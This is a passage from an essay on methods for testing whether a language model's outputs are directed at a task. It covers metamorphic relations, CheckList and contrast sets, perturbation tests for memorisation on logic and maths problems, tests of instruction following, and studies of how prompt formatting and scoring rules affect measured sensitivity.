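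The tester also has to compare answers rather than strings, and so needs a rule for extracting the answer from the text. "57" and "The answer is 57" are different strings, but a model should not fail for switching between them. A model that repeats the question in its reply would likewise produce a different string for 24 + 33 even though its answer was the same.

Finally, the definition does not work for tasks that call for variation. Harding and Sharadin say that "outputting a random number between 50 and 60" explains the third dialogue better than addition does. But a model that does this properly will often change its output after an irrelevant rewording, so by the literal test its output is not directed at picking a random number either.

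### Comparing patterns of outputs

These problems all arise because the two conditions concern only whether an output changes, while a task usually determines *how* it should change. If the task is addition, the output should rise by one when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, and stay the same when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 33. A better test would compare how outputs vary across many inputs with how the task requires them to vary.

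Software engineers have a way of writing down such patterns. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose outputs are hard to check. For example, when a program finds the shortest route through a large network, an engineer may have no practical way of telling whether a shorter one exists. But the engineer knows that if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B should equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives two different distances, it contains a fault.

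Reversing the route is like changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33, because the query changes but the right answer does not. Chen and colleagues also discuss a program that solves simultaneous equations. Swapping two of the equations changes the program's input but not the solution. Reversing the route and swapping the equations are both useful tests because a faulty program may produce a different output.

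Another example from Chen and colleagues shows how a faulty program can give a right answer. The program searches for a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining part and discarding the half that cannot contain the number. A mistake in the code makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the right. It still correctly finds 25 in position 6. They would then test it on the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, which are in positions 5 and 7, and it would find neither.

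*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes the method as checking relations among several runs, instead of checking each output against a known answer. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the standard form of such a *metamorphic relation*. For two inputs it is

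R_i(x, x′) ⇒ R_o(M(x), M(x′))

If the relation R_i holds between the inputs, then the relation R_o should hold between the outputs. In this form, the pattern for addition includes these relations:

| Change to "What is 23 + 34?" | Relation that addition calls for |
|---|---|
| Raise one number by 1 | The answer rises by 1 |
| Raise one number by 1 and lower the other by 1 | The answer stays the same |
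| Swap the numbers | The answer stays the same |
| Reword the question | The answer stays the same |
| Double both numbers | The answer doubles |

Under the restated test, an output is directed at a task if the pattern that the task calls for predicts the model's answers to the original input and a range of changed inputs better than the pattern of any rival task. This keeps Harding and Sharadin's view of what makes an explanation good and replaces only the two conditions they use to apply it.

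The repaired test handles 24 + 33, because addition now predicts an unchanged answer. It also allows for occasional slips, since the task only has to predict outputs better than its rivals, not predict every one. When sampling makes the answers vary, the tester can run each input many times and compare how often each answer appears. If the task is to pick a random number, the answers should be spread evenly from 50 to 60, whatever the sum in the question. If the tester changes 60 to 70 in the instruction, the spread should widen.

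Comparing relations between outputs also keeps attempts separate from successes. The model whose answers are always ten too high satisfies the first four relations in the table but fails the last, because it outputs 67 for the original sum and 124, rather than 134, for 46 + 68. A tester therefore has to decide how much weight to give each relation. This model's outputs also fit the task of adding the two numbers and then adding ten, and a tester cannot tell from the relations between its answers whether the extra ten is a mistake.

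A very inaccurate model is harder to assess. If its errors follow no pattern, its outputs may look much like guesses. There may still be partial evidence, such as answers that get larger as the numbers do or that usually end in the right digit.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge another limit of their definition, which is that some tasks, such as translation, may allow no irrelevant changes to the input. Relations can help here because they can be partial. If "car" replaces "bicycle" in a sentence, a tester can expect the word for the vehicle to change and most of the rest of the translation to stay the same, without knowing the ideal translation of either sentence.

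Cho and colleagues found 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks in the research literature. Most require an equivalent output after a change to the input such as a synonym or a typing error, but others require a different, opposite or stronger output. One leaves the input unchanged and requires an equivalent output on a second run. This gives a baseline for a model that samples. If its output changes as often without a relevant change to the input as with one, those changes are not evidence of sensitivity.

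Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests. In one case, GPT-4 said that a statement neither followed from another nor contradicted it, but when the input was paraphrased, it said that the statement did follow. At least one of these answers had to be wrong, which they could tell without a label for either input. They examined 937 violations by hand and put the average rate of true positives at around 60%, so a violation on its own is weak evidence of a fault. Variation between identical runs was not a major concern in their experiments.

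Unlike Harding and Sharadin, Cho and colleagues keep the instructions to the model fixed and change only the text it has to process. They treat changes to the instructions, such as asking for "the sum of" two numbers, as a separate subject. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper about the software they built, still calls metamorphic testing of large language models "unexpectedly underexplored".

### CheckList and contrast sets

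Language-processing researchers were using similar tests before large language models became widespread. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software that borrows from metamorphic testing. Its *invariance tests* change the input in ways that should not affect the model's answer, while its *directional expectation tests* make changes that should shift the answer in a known direction or to a known value. CheckList also includes simple questions with known answers.

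For example, changing the place name in a tweet addressed to an airline should not affect whether a model classifies the tweet as positive or negative. Google's commercial model changed its prediction in 20.8% of such tests. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its score more positive, but such additions noticeably raised Google's score in 34.6% of tests, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's model. For this directional test, the tester only needs to know which way the score should not move, not what the score should be.

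CheckList sorts changes by their effect on the right answer, so it avoids the problem with 24 + 33. Ribeiro and colleagues show this with a task in which a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. If they replace a person's name with the same new name in both questions, the answer should stay the same. If they replace the name in only one of two duplicate questions, the questions are no longer duplicates. BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained further on this task, failed 11.8% of the tests that changed both names and 35.1% of those that changed one, although its accuracy on the ordinary test set was 91.1%. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's text-editing methods to large language models.

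Contrast sets mainly test sensitivity. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew a benchmark well to make small edits to its questions that would usually change the right answer. One edit to a film review turned a complaint that a director's effort added up to "so very little" into praise for effort that came "to fruition". The team made such sets for ten benchmarks and tested a leading model of the time on each.

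On DROP, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning about numbers in a passage, the model's score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the edited ones. On film reviews, it fell from 93.8 to 84.2. The edited questions could have been harder, so Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the benchmarks, with different people writing and answering the questions. They scored 94.3 on the film reviews before the edits and 93.9 after. Their score fell further, from 95.2 to 88.4, on a benchmark about tracking who or what a passage refers to, but the model's score on that benchmark fell by more than twice as much.

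Gardner and colleagues also measured *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which the model answered the original question and every edited version correctly. A program that analyses grammar scored only 17.3%. It had to work out, for example, that "with forks" describes the eating in "We ate spaghetti with forks", whereas "with meatballs" would describe the spaghetti. The program failed on sensitivity, because it almost always kept the same analysis when the phrase changed.

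Contrast consistency is stricter than Harding and Sharadin's definition because it requires correct answers. The model that always makes a mistake in the tens column would score zero on it. This makes sense for Gardner and colleagues, who wanted to know whether models had mastered a task. But we can't tell from a low score whether a model was attempting the task badly or doing something else.

Gardner and colleagues add that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". They can show that a model does not follow the correct pattern near a given question, but they cannot confirm that it does, because nobody can write every possible variation. The same is true of any finite set of changes to a sum. If a model outputs 58 for 24 + 34 and 57 for the changed question, this is strong evidence that it doesn't always output the same number, and some evidence that it doesn't pick numbers at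 random. It could still have memorised both answers.

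## Choosing the changes to the input

For addition, a tester can easily rule out memorised answers by using pairs of twelve-digit numbers, since no training text could contain more than a tiny share of them. Most tasks don't have such a large supply of new queries, so the tester has to make them by changing old ones. The choice of changes determines which rival explanations the test can rule out.

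### Changing one statement in a puzzle

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions for a good relevant change, using puzzles about knights and knaves. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights." Bob's claim cannot be true, because Ann would then be a knight who had called another knight a knave. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Bob instead says "Exactly one of us is a knight", similar reasoning shows that Bob is the knight and Ann the knave, so a model that repeated the first answer would be wrong about both.

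Their conditions all help a tester to interpret what the model does next:

| Condition on the change | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The edit is small | The model may not recognise the puzzle, so the tester learns little about whether it had memorised the answer |
| The same principle solves the new puzzle | The model may fail because it lacks some other skill |
| The new puzzle is about as difficult | The model may reason about both puzzles but manage only the easier one |
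| The answer is different | A memorised answer would still be right |
| The new puzzle has exactly one answer | The old answer might remain one of several right ones |

Xie and colleagues wrote software to meet these conditions. It stores a puzzle with N people as a logical formula:

(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N)

Here B_i is true if person i is truthful, and S_i is what that person says. The formula requires each person to be truthful exactly when their statement is true. The software replaces one statement, or part of one, and then tries every combination of knights and knaves (256 for eight people). It keeps the new puzzle only if exactly one combination works and that combination differs from the old solution.

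To measure memorisation, Xie and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy by the share of its solved puzzles that it fails to solve again after the change:

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR) = (correct − consistently correct) / total

The consistency ratio (CR) is the share of solved puzzles that the model also solves in their changed form. The memorisation score is accuracy multiplied by (1 − CR). If a model solves 90 puzzles out of 100 and still solves 40 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5. The formula includes accuracy because a model that solves nothing gives no sign of having memorised anything. A low score therefore suggests reasoning only if accuracy is high.

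They then *fine-tuned* Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which means they trained each model further on a narrow set of examples. In the main experiments, each training set contained at most 1,000 puzzles. GPT-4o mini solved nearly all of its training puzzles. On the training puzzles with eight people, the memorisation score reached about 0.5. Scores were higher when the logic of the puzzle changed than when only the wording did, so a tester who only reworded the puzzles would have missed much of the memorisation.

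The models had also learned something about solving such puzzles. After Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no worked solutions, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Llama 3 8B improved on new puzzles after training on answers that were each wrong about at least one person, and memorising those answers could not explain the improvement.

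A model's score can rise even as it still solves a larger share of its solved puzzles after they are changed. Suppose that early in training a model solves 20 puzzles out of 100 and still solves 5 of them after the change, while later it solves 90 and still solves 45. Its score rises from 0.15 to 0.45, although the share it still solves has doubled. Xie and colleagues observed both increases in Llama 3 8B. An unreliable reasoner can also get a positive score without memorising anything. A model with an even chance of solving any puzzle, changed or not, would score 0.25. A tester therefore needs to compare the model's score with its score on puzzles it has never seen. The fine-tuned models did generally score higher on their training puzzles than on new ones.

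The score also treats all wrong answers alike. Giving the old answer to the changed puzzle is evidence of recall, but a model that gives a different wrong answer may have tried to solve the puzzle and made a mistake. A test that measures attempts rather than successes therefore has to record which wrong answer the model gave.

A wrong answer can help show which task a model was attempting. Xie and colleagues swapped the roles of knights and knaves, so that knights always lied, and the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell to nearly zero. Guessing would do better on a small puzzle, since a guess about three people is right one time in eight. But a model that solved the puzzle and then used the words in their usual sense would be wrong about everyone. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models may have disregarded the new definitions because they associate knights with honesty. If so, the models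 were attempting the ordinary puzzle, and the near-zero score is not evidence that they couldn't reason.

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) applies the same approach to arithmetic word problems. Software replaces the numbers, keeps the structure of the problem and recomputes the answer. The tester again has to monitor the difficulty, because 23 × 34 is harder than 20 × 30 even though the method is the same. New numbers can also make a question unrealistic, for example by involving half a passenger.

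### When the familiar method stops working

Changing the numbers in a problem can expose a memorised answer but not a memorised method, because the method still gives the right result. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a test for memorised methods from 279 problems in the hardest category of MATH, a benchmark of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple variant of each problem, which the original method still solved, and a hard variant, which it did not. They kept the edits as small as possible and made sure that the answer changed, and someone else checked each new problem.

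In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The task is to find the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three, ten of which are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first and second presenters must be neighbours, as must the second and third. The three must still sit consecutively, but with the second presenter in the middle. This is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gave 1/12 for the hard version, on the grounds that all three must sit consecutively.

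Huang and colleagues tested 18 models. These are some of the results, as percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Original problems | Old method still works | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
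| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Results for MetaMath, a small model specialised in mathematics, show that memorised problems can raise a score. MATH has a training portion, which developers may use to train models, and a test portion. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training portion but only 5.2% of those from the test portion. After the simple alteration, it solved between 7% and 8% of the problems from each portion.

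The strongest models lost little or no accuracy on the simple alteration and between 14 and 16 percentage points on the hard one. The hard versions require more advanced mathematics, so even a model that approached every problem afresh would do worse on them, and the loss does not establish that the models were misapplying a memorised method. Huang and colleagues therefore inspected 20 errors by hand, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. The sample is small, but it is better evidence about what the models were doing than the fall in accuracy is.

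Some of these errors are easy to recognise. One original problem asks for all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and the hard version gives a different equation and asks only for the smallest. o1-mini solved the new equation but listed every solution, as the original problem had asked, answering "10 and 13" when the right answer was 10. Huang and colleagues repeated this problem 20 times, and o1-mini got it wrong five times, always with this same mistake.

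On the seating problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of 20 runs. About three in ten of its mistakes fit the pattern of reducing the new problem to the old one. The same model may therefore attempt the new problem in one run and fall back on the old one in the next. Whether an output was an attempt has to be judged separately for each output, and one run is not enough to show how the model usually behaves.

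A tester can work out in advance what the old method would produce. If a model then gives 1/12, the explanation that it solved the familiar problem is better than the explanation that it tried to solve the new one and made a mistake. Huang and colleagues counted how often a model's wrong answer to a hard version matched the original answer. Such matches made up less than 10% of the errors for all but three models, o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. So checking for matches alone misses most of the ways a familiar problem can interfere.

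They also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped models solve some of the hard versions but misled them on others, and most models gained less than five percentage points overall. A tester can use such a prompt to see whether the model detects that the new problem differs from the example.

These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and there is less evidence on later ones. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a similar fault in models that write out long chains of reasoning. Given a simplified card-guessing puzzle, these models still assumed the more complicated two-card set-up. *RIDE* (2025) reports that rewriting competition problems lowered the scores of nearly all models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, by an average of 21.73% of their original score. But its method deliberately makes the problems harder, so we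 cannot tell how much of the decline was due to memorisation.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes another kind of change, in which an expert alters a problem so that it has no solution. A model that merely carries out the usual steps will probably produce an answer anyway. In two published examples, one with Qwen3.5 and one with Qwen3-8B (both from Alibaba), accuracy fell from 100% on the original problem to 10% on the version without a solution. Each example is a single problem chosen to show that the method can disrupt a model, so these results don't show how common such failures are.

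### Changing the instruction

All of these tests keep the instruction the same. But sometimes a tester wants to know whether the model is doing what the prompt asks or what it usually does with that kind of text. The task is then "follow this instruction", and the instruction becomes part of the query. The tester changes what the instruction asks for and keeps the rest of the text the same.

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) reports an early experiment of this kind. It used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Webson and Pavlick put pairs of sentences into more than 30 templates. Some described the task properly ("Are we justified in saying that…?"), while others asked for something else, such as whether the text was sports news. Others contained an irrelevant remark about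 boiling fish flakes for stock, or had no words apart from the two sentences. The models answered yes or no in every case, and Webson and Pavlick scored all the answers as judgements about whether the second sentence followed from the first.

A model that followed instructions should score badly when an irrelevant template asks about sports news. But after the models had learned from a few labelled examples, irrelevant templates worked as well as proper instructions, even for GPT-3, the largest model tested. This is weaker evidence against instruction-following than it seems, because the labelled examples showed what the experimenters wanted. A sensible person might also follow the examples and ignore a baffling instruction.

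The runs without examples are more informative. Most models scored barely above chance in them, but T0, which was trained on hundreds of written prompts for other tasks, did better. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0 did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. The largest version, T0++, scored differently on each kind of template, though Webson and Pavlick thought it still scored too well on the misleading ones.

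T0 is an old model, but small recent models show the same weakness. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave Qwen models of several sizes instructions that conflicted with the usual task. The small models routinely ignored these instructions and did the usual task competently. Larger models showed a clear gap between the usual and the conflicting instructions, and following the instruction generally improved with size, though not on every task. Farajidizaji and Raina point out that a model that ignores the unusual instruction still looks accurate if the tester scores it against the original answers. The tester therefore needs a second answer key for the task that the prompt requests.

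*Inverse IFEval* (2025) offers testers eight types of instruction that conflict with habits formed in training, including requests for code without comments and for deliberately wrong answers. A request for a wrong answer to 23 + 34 distinguishes a model that is adding, which will output 57, from one that is complying, which will not. An output of 67 complies with the request, but it could also come from a model that ignored the request and added incorrectly, so the tester has to know how often the model makes such errors on the plain question.

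Another useful change is to remove the instruction altogether, as one experiment in *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) does, to see whether models can infer the task from a question and its answer options. If a model does equally well without the instruction, its score with the instruction is no evidence that the model was following it.

### Checking that a rewording keeps the query

A careless rewording can change the query. If a tester's paraphrase turns 23 + 34 into 23 + 43, a model that adds correctly will change its answer, and the test will record a failure of invariance.

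The safest method is to begin with the query in an abstract form and generate the text from it, so that the query stays the same by construction. The software for the knights-and-knaves puzzles can give the people unusual names or reorder their statements without changing the logical formula. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* similarly renames the variables in a problem or moves its mathematical structure to a different setting. Which features belong to the query still depends on the task, since reordering the statements would change the query if the question were who spoke first.

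Ordinary prose has no underlying formula, so the tester needs a paraphrase or a translation. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) had the model under test, GPT-3.5, write its own. They reasoned that if a model understands its paraphrase and the original to mean the same thing, it should treat them alike. This avoids judging the model by someone else's idea of what the sentences mean. But the model may be a bad translator, and Ohmer and colleagues took some trouble to rule this out.

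Native speakers who were also fluent in English judged the translated and paraphrased instructions largely correct. For sums written out in words, the team checked the numbers automatically. GPT-3.5 had translated both numbers correctly in 99.6% of the German sums but only 81.0% of the Swedish ones. Almost one in five Swedish sums therefore differed from the original, but inconsistent answers were far more common than that. The team had to discard the paraphrases of one reading-comprehension benchmark because GPT-3.5 sometimes ignored the passage or answered the question instead of rewording it.

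For the longer texts, Ohmer and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's translations with existing reference translations. Answers were at most slightly more consistent when the translations were better. Restricting the test to the best translations changed consistency by less than three percentage points, and using the reference translations instead of GPT-3.5's lowered it in six cases out of seven. So bad translation was not the main reason for the inconsistent answers.

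Two texts can be very similar and still contain different queries, so it is unreliable to accept a paraphrase just because software rates its similarity to the original above some threshold. Huang and colleagues used a standard measure of similarity in meaning to search the 279 original problems for the closest match to each altered one. The correct original nearly always came first, even for the hard versions, which need a different method and have a different answer.

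It is also unclear how much rewording is enough. Harding and Sharadin credit a reviewer with the point that a model may still rely on memorised text after a light paraphrase. A model that recalls the answer to "What is 23 + 34?" may well recall it for "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" Staying close to the original therefore makes a relevant change a harder test, because the model is more likely to repeat the old answer, but it makes an irrelevant change easier to pass from memory.

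Repeated runs of the same input give a baseline here too. Ohmer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 who had won various medals in Olympic downhill skiing. It gave the same answer 88.9% of the time when the question was repeated word for word, but only 61.5% of the time when it was paraphrased. The model was about equally accurate with either wording, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed almost all of the effect.

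Matching wrong answers can be more informative than matching right ones. Ohmer and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that gives Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German. The model could have learned the right answer, Rabat, separately from texts in each language, but the same mistake in both is less likely to be a coincidence. GPT-3.5 was less consistent when it was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that some of its agreement came from having learned the right answer independently in each language.

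### Misreading the task or failing to carry it out

When a reworded input gets a different answer, the model may have taken the instruction to mean something else, or it may have understood the instruction but handled the data differently. Ohmer and colleagues separated these possibilities by translating or paraphrasing only the instruction in some runs and only the data in others. They compare the first kind of run to being asked, in a language you barely know, about two English sentences, and the second to being asked in English about two sentences in that language.

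These are their results for translation from English into German, as the percentage of items on which GPT-3.5 gave the same answer as before:

| Task | Only the instruction translated | Only the data translated |
|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 77.8 | 81.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 57.9 | 88.5 |
| Which of two alternatives is more plausible? | 94.0 | 88.6 |
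| Answer a question about a passage | 94.1 | 84.7 |

The second task had a long instruction that defined three possible answers, and translating it disrupted the model far more than translating the sentences did. For the two tasks at the bottom, which had simpler instructions, changing the data did more harm. If answers shift when only the instruction is reworded, the model may have taken on a slightly different task. If only the data changed, it was more likely pursuing the same task with uneven success.

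However, the figures for the instructions are based on very few wordings. Each task had one English instruction, so a single awkward phrase in its translation could affect every item. On the second task, translating the instruction into Swedish instead of German left 82.4% of the answers unchanged. A tester would do better to write several versions of the instruction and check whether the problem is specific to one of them. GPT-3.5 dates from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence of how consistent current models are, but the method of varying the two parts separately does not depend on the model.

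### Tasks in which almost every edit matters

Harding and Sharadin suggest that translation may allow no irrelevant changes to the input. This seems right for a program that takes a sentence and returns its translation, because the sentence is the query and changing any word makes it a different sentence.

But a language model usually also receives an instruction. Rewording "Translate this into French" as "Give the French for this" doesn't change the sentence to be translated, so the change is irrelevant by their definition. The tester can also add a typing error that leaves the intended word obvious. This does change the sentence, strictly speaking, but a translator who works from the meaning would ignore the error.

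These tests are weaker for translation than for addition because a sentence has many good translations. A model can produce a different one after a rewording without making an error, so the result depends on the rule for deciding when two outputs are equivalent. Some very specific tasks are even harder to test this way. If the task is to copy a text exactly, every character of the text is part of the query, so only the surrounding instruction can be varied.

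### Edits that testers could disagree about

Suppose the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the tester adds a request to look out for contradictions. The sentences and the three possible answers stay the same. A human proofreader given this request would probably report more borderline contradictions, and nobody would conclude that the proofreader had stopped doing the job. A model that changes its answers in the same way has therefore not clearly stopped doing the task, although one could argue that the request is irrelevant and that the model has failed a test of invariance.

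Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, tested three small models with prompts of this kind. They gave each pair of sentences to the model with a neutral prompt and with prompts that emphasised one of the three answers, and found that the emphasis measurably changed the models' judgements. Rather than treat every change as an error, they measured its direction. For an answer c, the shift is

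BiasShift_c = P(answer c | prompt emphasising c) − P(answer c | neutral prompt)

If a model calls 30% of pairs contradictions with the neutral prompt and 42% with the prompt about contradictions, the shift is 12 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also measured whether the model found more of the genuine contradictions. A tester can use both figures to tell whether the emphasis helped the model notice real contradictions or only made it more likely to answer "contradiction".

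Whether an edit is relevant depends on what the tester means by the task, which the measurement can't settle. The tester has to decide this before seeing any outputs. Otherwise they can too easily call an edit irrelevant when the model changes its answer and relevant when it doesn't. It can help to ask several competent people to do the task with both the original and the edited prompt. If their answers change too, the edit is a poor test of invariance.

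### Changes the model could meet in use

Under Harding and Sharadin's rule, a tester should consider only changes that could occur where the model will be used. If all of a product's users write in English, it doesn't matter that translating their questions into German would change the answers. The rule suits a firm that wants to know whether its product will keep working. It would allow unanswerable questions, since real users ask them, but probably not puzzles in which knights lie.

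Yet the strangest inputs are often the best at separating two explanations. *Inverse IFEval* defends its odd instructions as a measure of how far a model's ability to follow instructions generalises, and does not claim that they are useful in practice. The rule is less suited to measuring generalisation. Harding and Sharadin themselves tie it to claims about what a model can do in a particular setting, and someone who wants to know what a model is doing in general has no reason to test only the inputs its customers send.

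An unusual input may itself cause the behaviour it reveals. For example, a model that ignores a new definition of "knight" may still solve ordinary puzzles by reasoning about them. Its failure shows that it was not attempting the redefined puzzle, but does not show the same about the ordinary one.

### A checklist for the tester

1. Write down the task, and mark which part of the input contains the query.
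2. List what else the model might be doing, such as recalling an answer or applying a familiar method, and work out what output each would give after every planned change.
3. Make relevant changes small, and make sure that each produces a new query with a single, different answer. Recompute the answer with a program or have a second person check it.
4. Keep the difficulty about the same. Where that is impossible, read the wrong answers before drawing conclusions from the score.
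5. Include some changes that defeat the usual method, and some that leave the problem without a solution.
6. Generate rewordings from a template if the task allows it. Otherwise, have a fluent reader confirm that each one leaves the right answer as it was.
7. Vary the instruction and the data separately, with several wordings of the instruction, and run the test once with no instruction at all.
8. Run every unchanged input several times, and include queries that the model cannot have seen.
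9. Decide which edits are of doubtful relevance before running the test, and report them separately.
10. Mark the changes that the model could meet in use, so that a reader can tell a result about the product from a result about the model.

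## Scoring the results

After running a set of changes, a tester has a pair of outputs for each input, one from the original and one from the changed version. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the tester checks whether the two outputs differ. Models seldom behave the same way on every pair, so the tester needs to measure how often the output changes after a relevant change to the input and how often it changes after an irrelevant one. Both rates depend on what the tester counts as a change in the output.

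### When two outputs count as the same

The strictest rule compares the exact text. It suits a task such as copying, where every character matters, but in most tasks it also counts differences that don't matter. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a Qwen3 model was sent the same request 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, according to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, a blog post about the work. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, so many of them may have given the same answer in slightly different words.

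A looser rule compares only the answers. A program extracts the answer from each text and puts it into a standard form. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, because the answer is a single letter. For sums, the program has to treat "57" and "fifty-seven" alike and pick the right number out of "23 plus 34 makes 57".

For free text, the tester can have a judge decide whether two outputs mean the same thing. The judge may be a person or another language model, and either will make mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of equivalent pairs as different, a model whose answers never change in meaning will appear to change them 5% of the time. The tester can check a judging model by varying its instructions while keeping the outputs fixed, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) does. If its verdicts change, the measurement is at fault, not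 the model under test.

To measure invariance, the judge has to compare the two outputs with each other. If it only marks each output right or wrong, it will treat 67 and 68 alike, since both are wrong answers to 23 + 34.

Results from some tasks can be compared without a judge. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) has models turn written theories into programs, then runs the programs on a fixed set of numerical inputs. Two programs can look different and still produce the same numbers.

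Other outputs agree only in part. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose 20 genes from the same data under different prompts. The study compares the lists by their Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of 20 with 16 genes in common have a similarity of 16/24, or 0.67. To count changes, a tester has to choose a cut-off below which two lists count as different.

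### The dispute over prompt formatting

The choice of scoring rule is central to a dispute about how easily irrelevant changes affect language models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts, such as the capitalisation of a label, the punctuation after it, or whether the answer options had letters or Roman numerals. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023, scored 76 percentage points higher with the best format than with the worst.

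That figure is an extreme. The median gap was 7.5 points across 53 tasks and several models, with ten formats for each task. The gap between the best and worst formats also tends to grow as testers try more formats, so gaps measured with different numbers of formats are hard to compare.

Sclar and colleagues mainly scored models by ranking the permitted answers by the probability the model gave them and taking the highest as its choice, so the model didn't have to write anything. When they instead checked whether the written output began with the expected answer, the gaps were even larger.

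Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such scoring methods create much of the apparent sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the prompt for each, and scored the results both by the usual methods and with a judge model. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the right answer and the tested model's response.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranking put the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 anywhere from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the prompts. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation could not be that far apart. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

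Scores could also be stable without the judge. For MATH, the competition problems from the previous section, the usual method already included software that detects when two expressions are algebraically equal, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. The scores were stable because the rule could match a right answer even in an unfamiliar form.

However, stable averages can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. For the rest, changing the prompt changed whether the answer was right, even though the models used greedy decoding. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the answers were all right or all wrong for only 52% of the questions.

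Hua and colleagues take these figures as further evidence of stability. The figures support stable averages, because losses on some questions can offset gains on others. They are weaker evidence of invariance, which concerns individual outputs, and they don't count switches from one wrong answer to another. Still, agreement across 12 prompts is a strict standard. If each prompt had an independent 2.6% chance of flipping the result for a question, only 73% of questions would keep the same result across all 12.

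Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in the same month, in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*. They changed only the character separating the worked examples in a prompt, and tested 30 options on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The best and worst separators differed by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". It averaged 69.3% across all 30, so "?" was unusually bad.

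Su and colleagues used standard evaluation software, and its rules for reading answers may account for part of these gaps. But they also examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B while it looked up entries in a dictionary given in the prompt. Its accuracy on this task ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. A measure of the network's attention to the relevant entry was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. So the separator probably affected how the network processed the examples, not just how it phrased the answer.

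Some evidence suggests that newer models' scores depend less on the prompt. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with no special prompt, an expert persona, or a constrained answer format. None of the models showed a statistically significant difference between these conditions. Because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference, the study also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, here two percentage points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed in all nine comparisons, while the small models passed in none because their scores varied too much.

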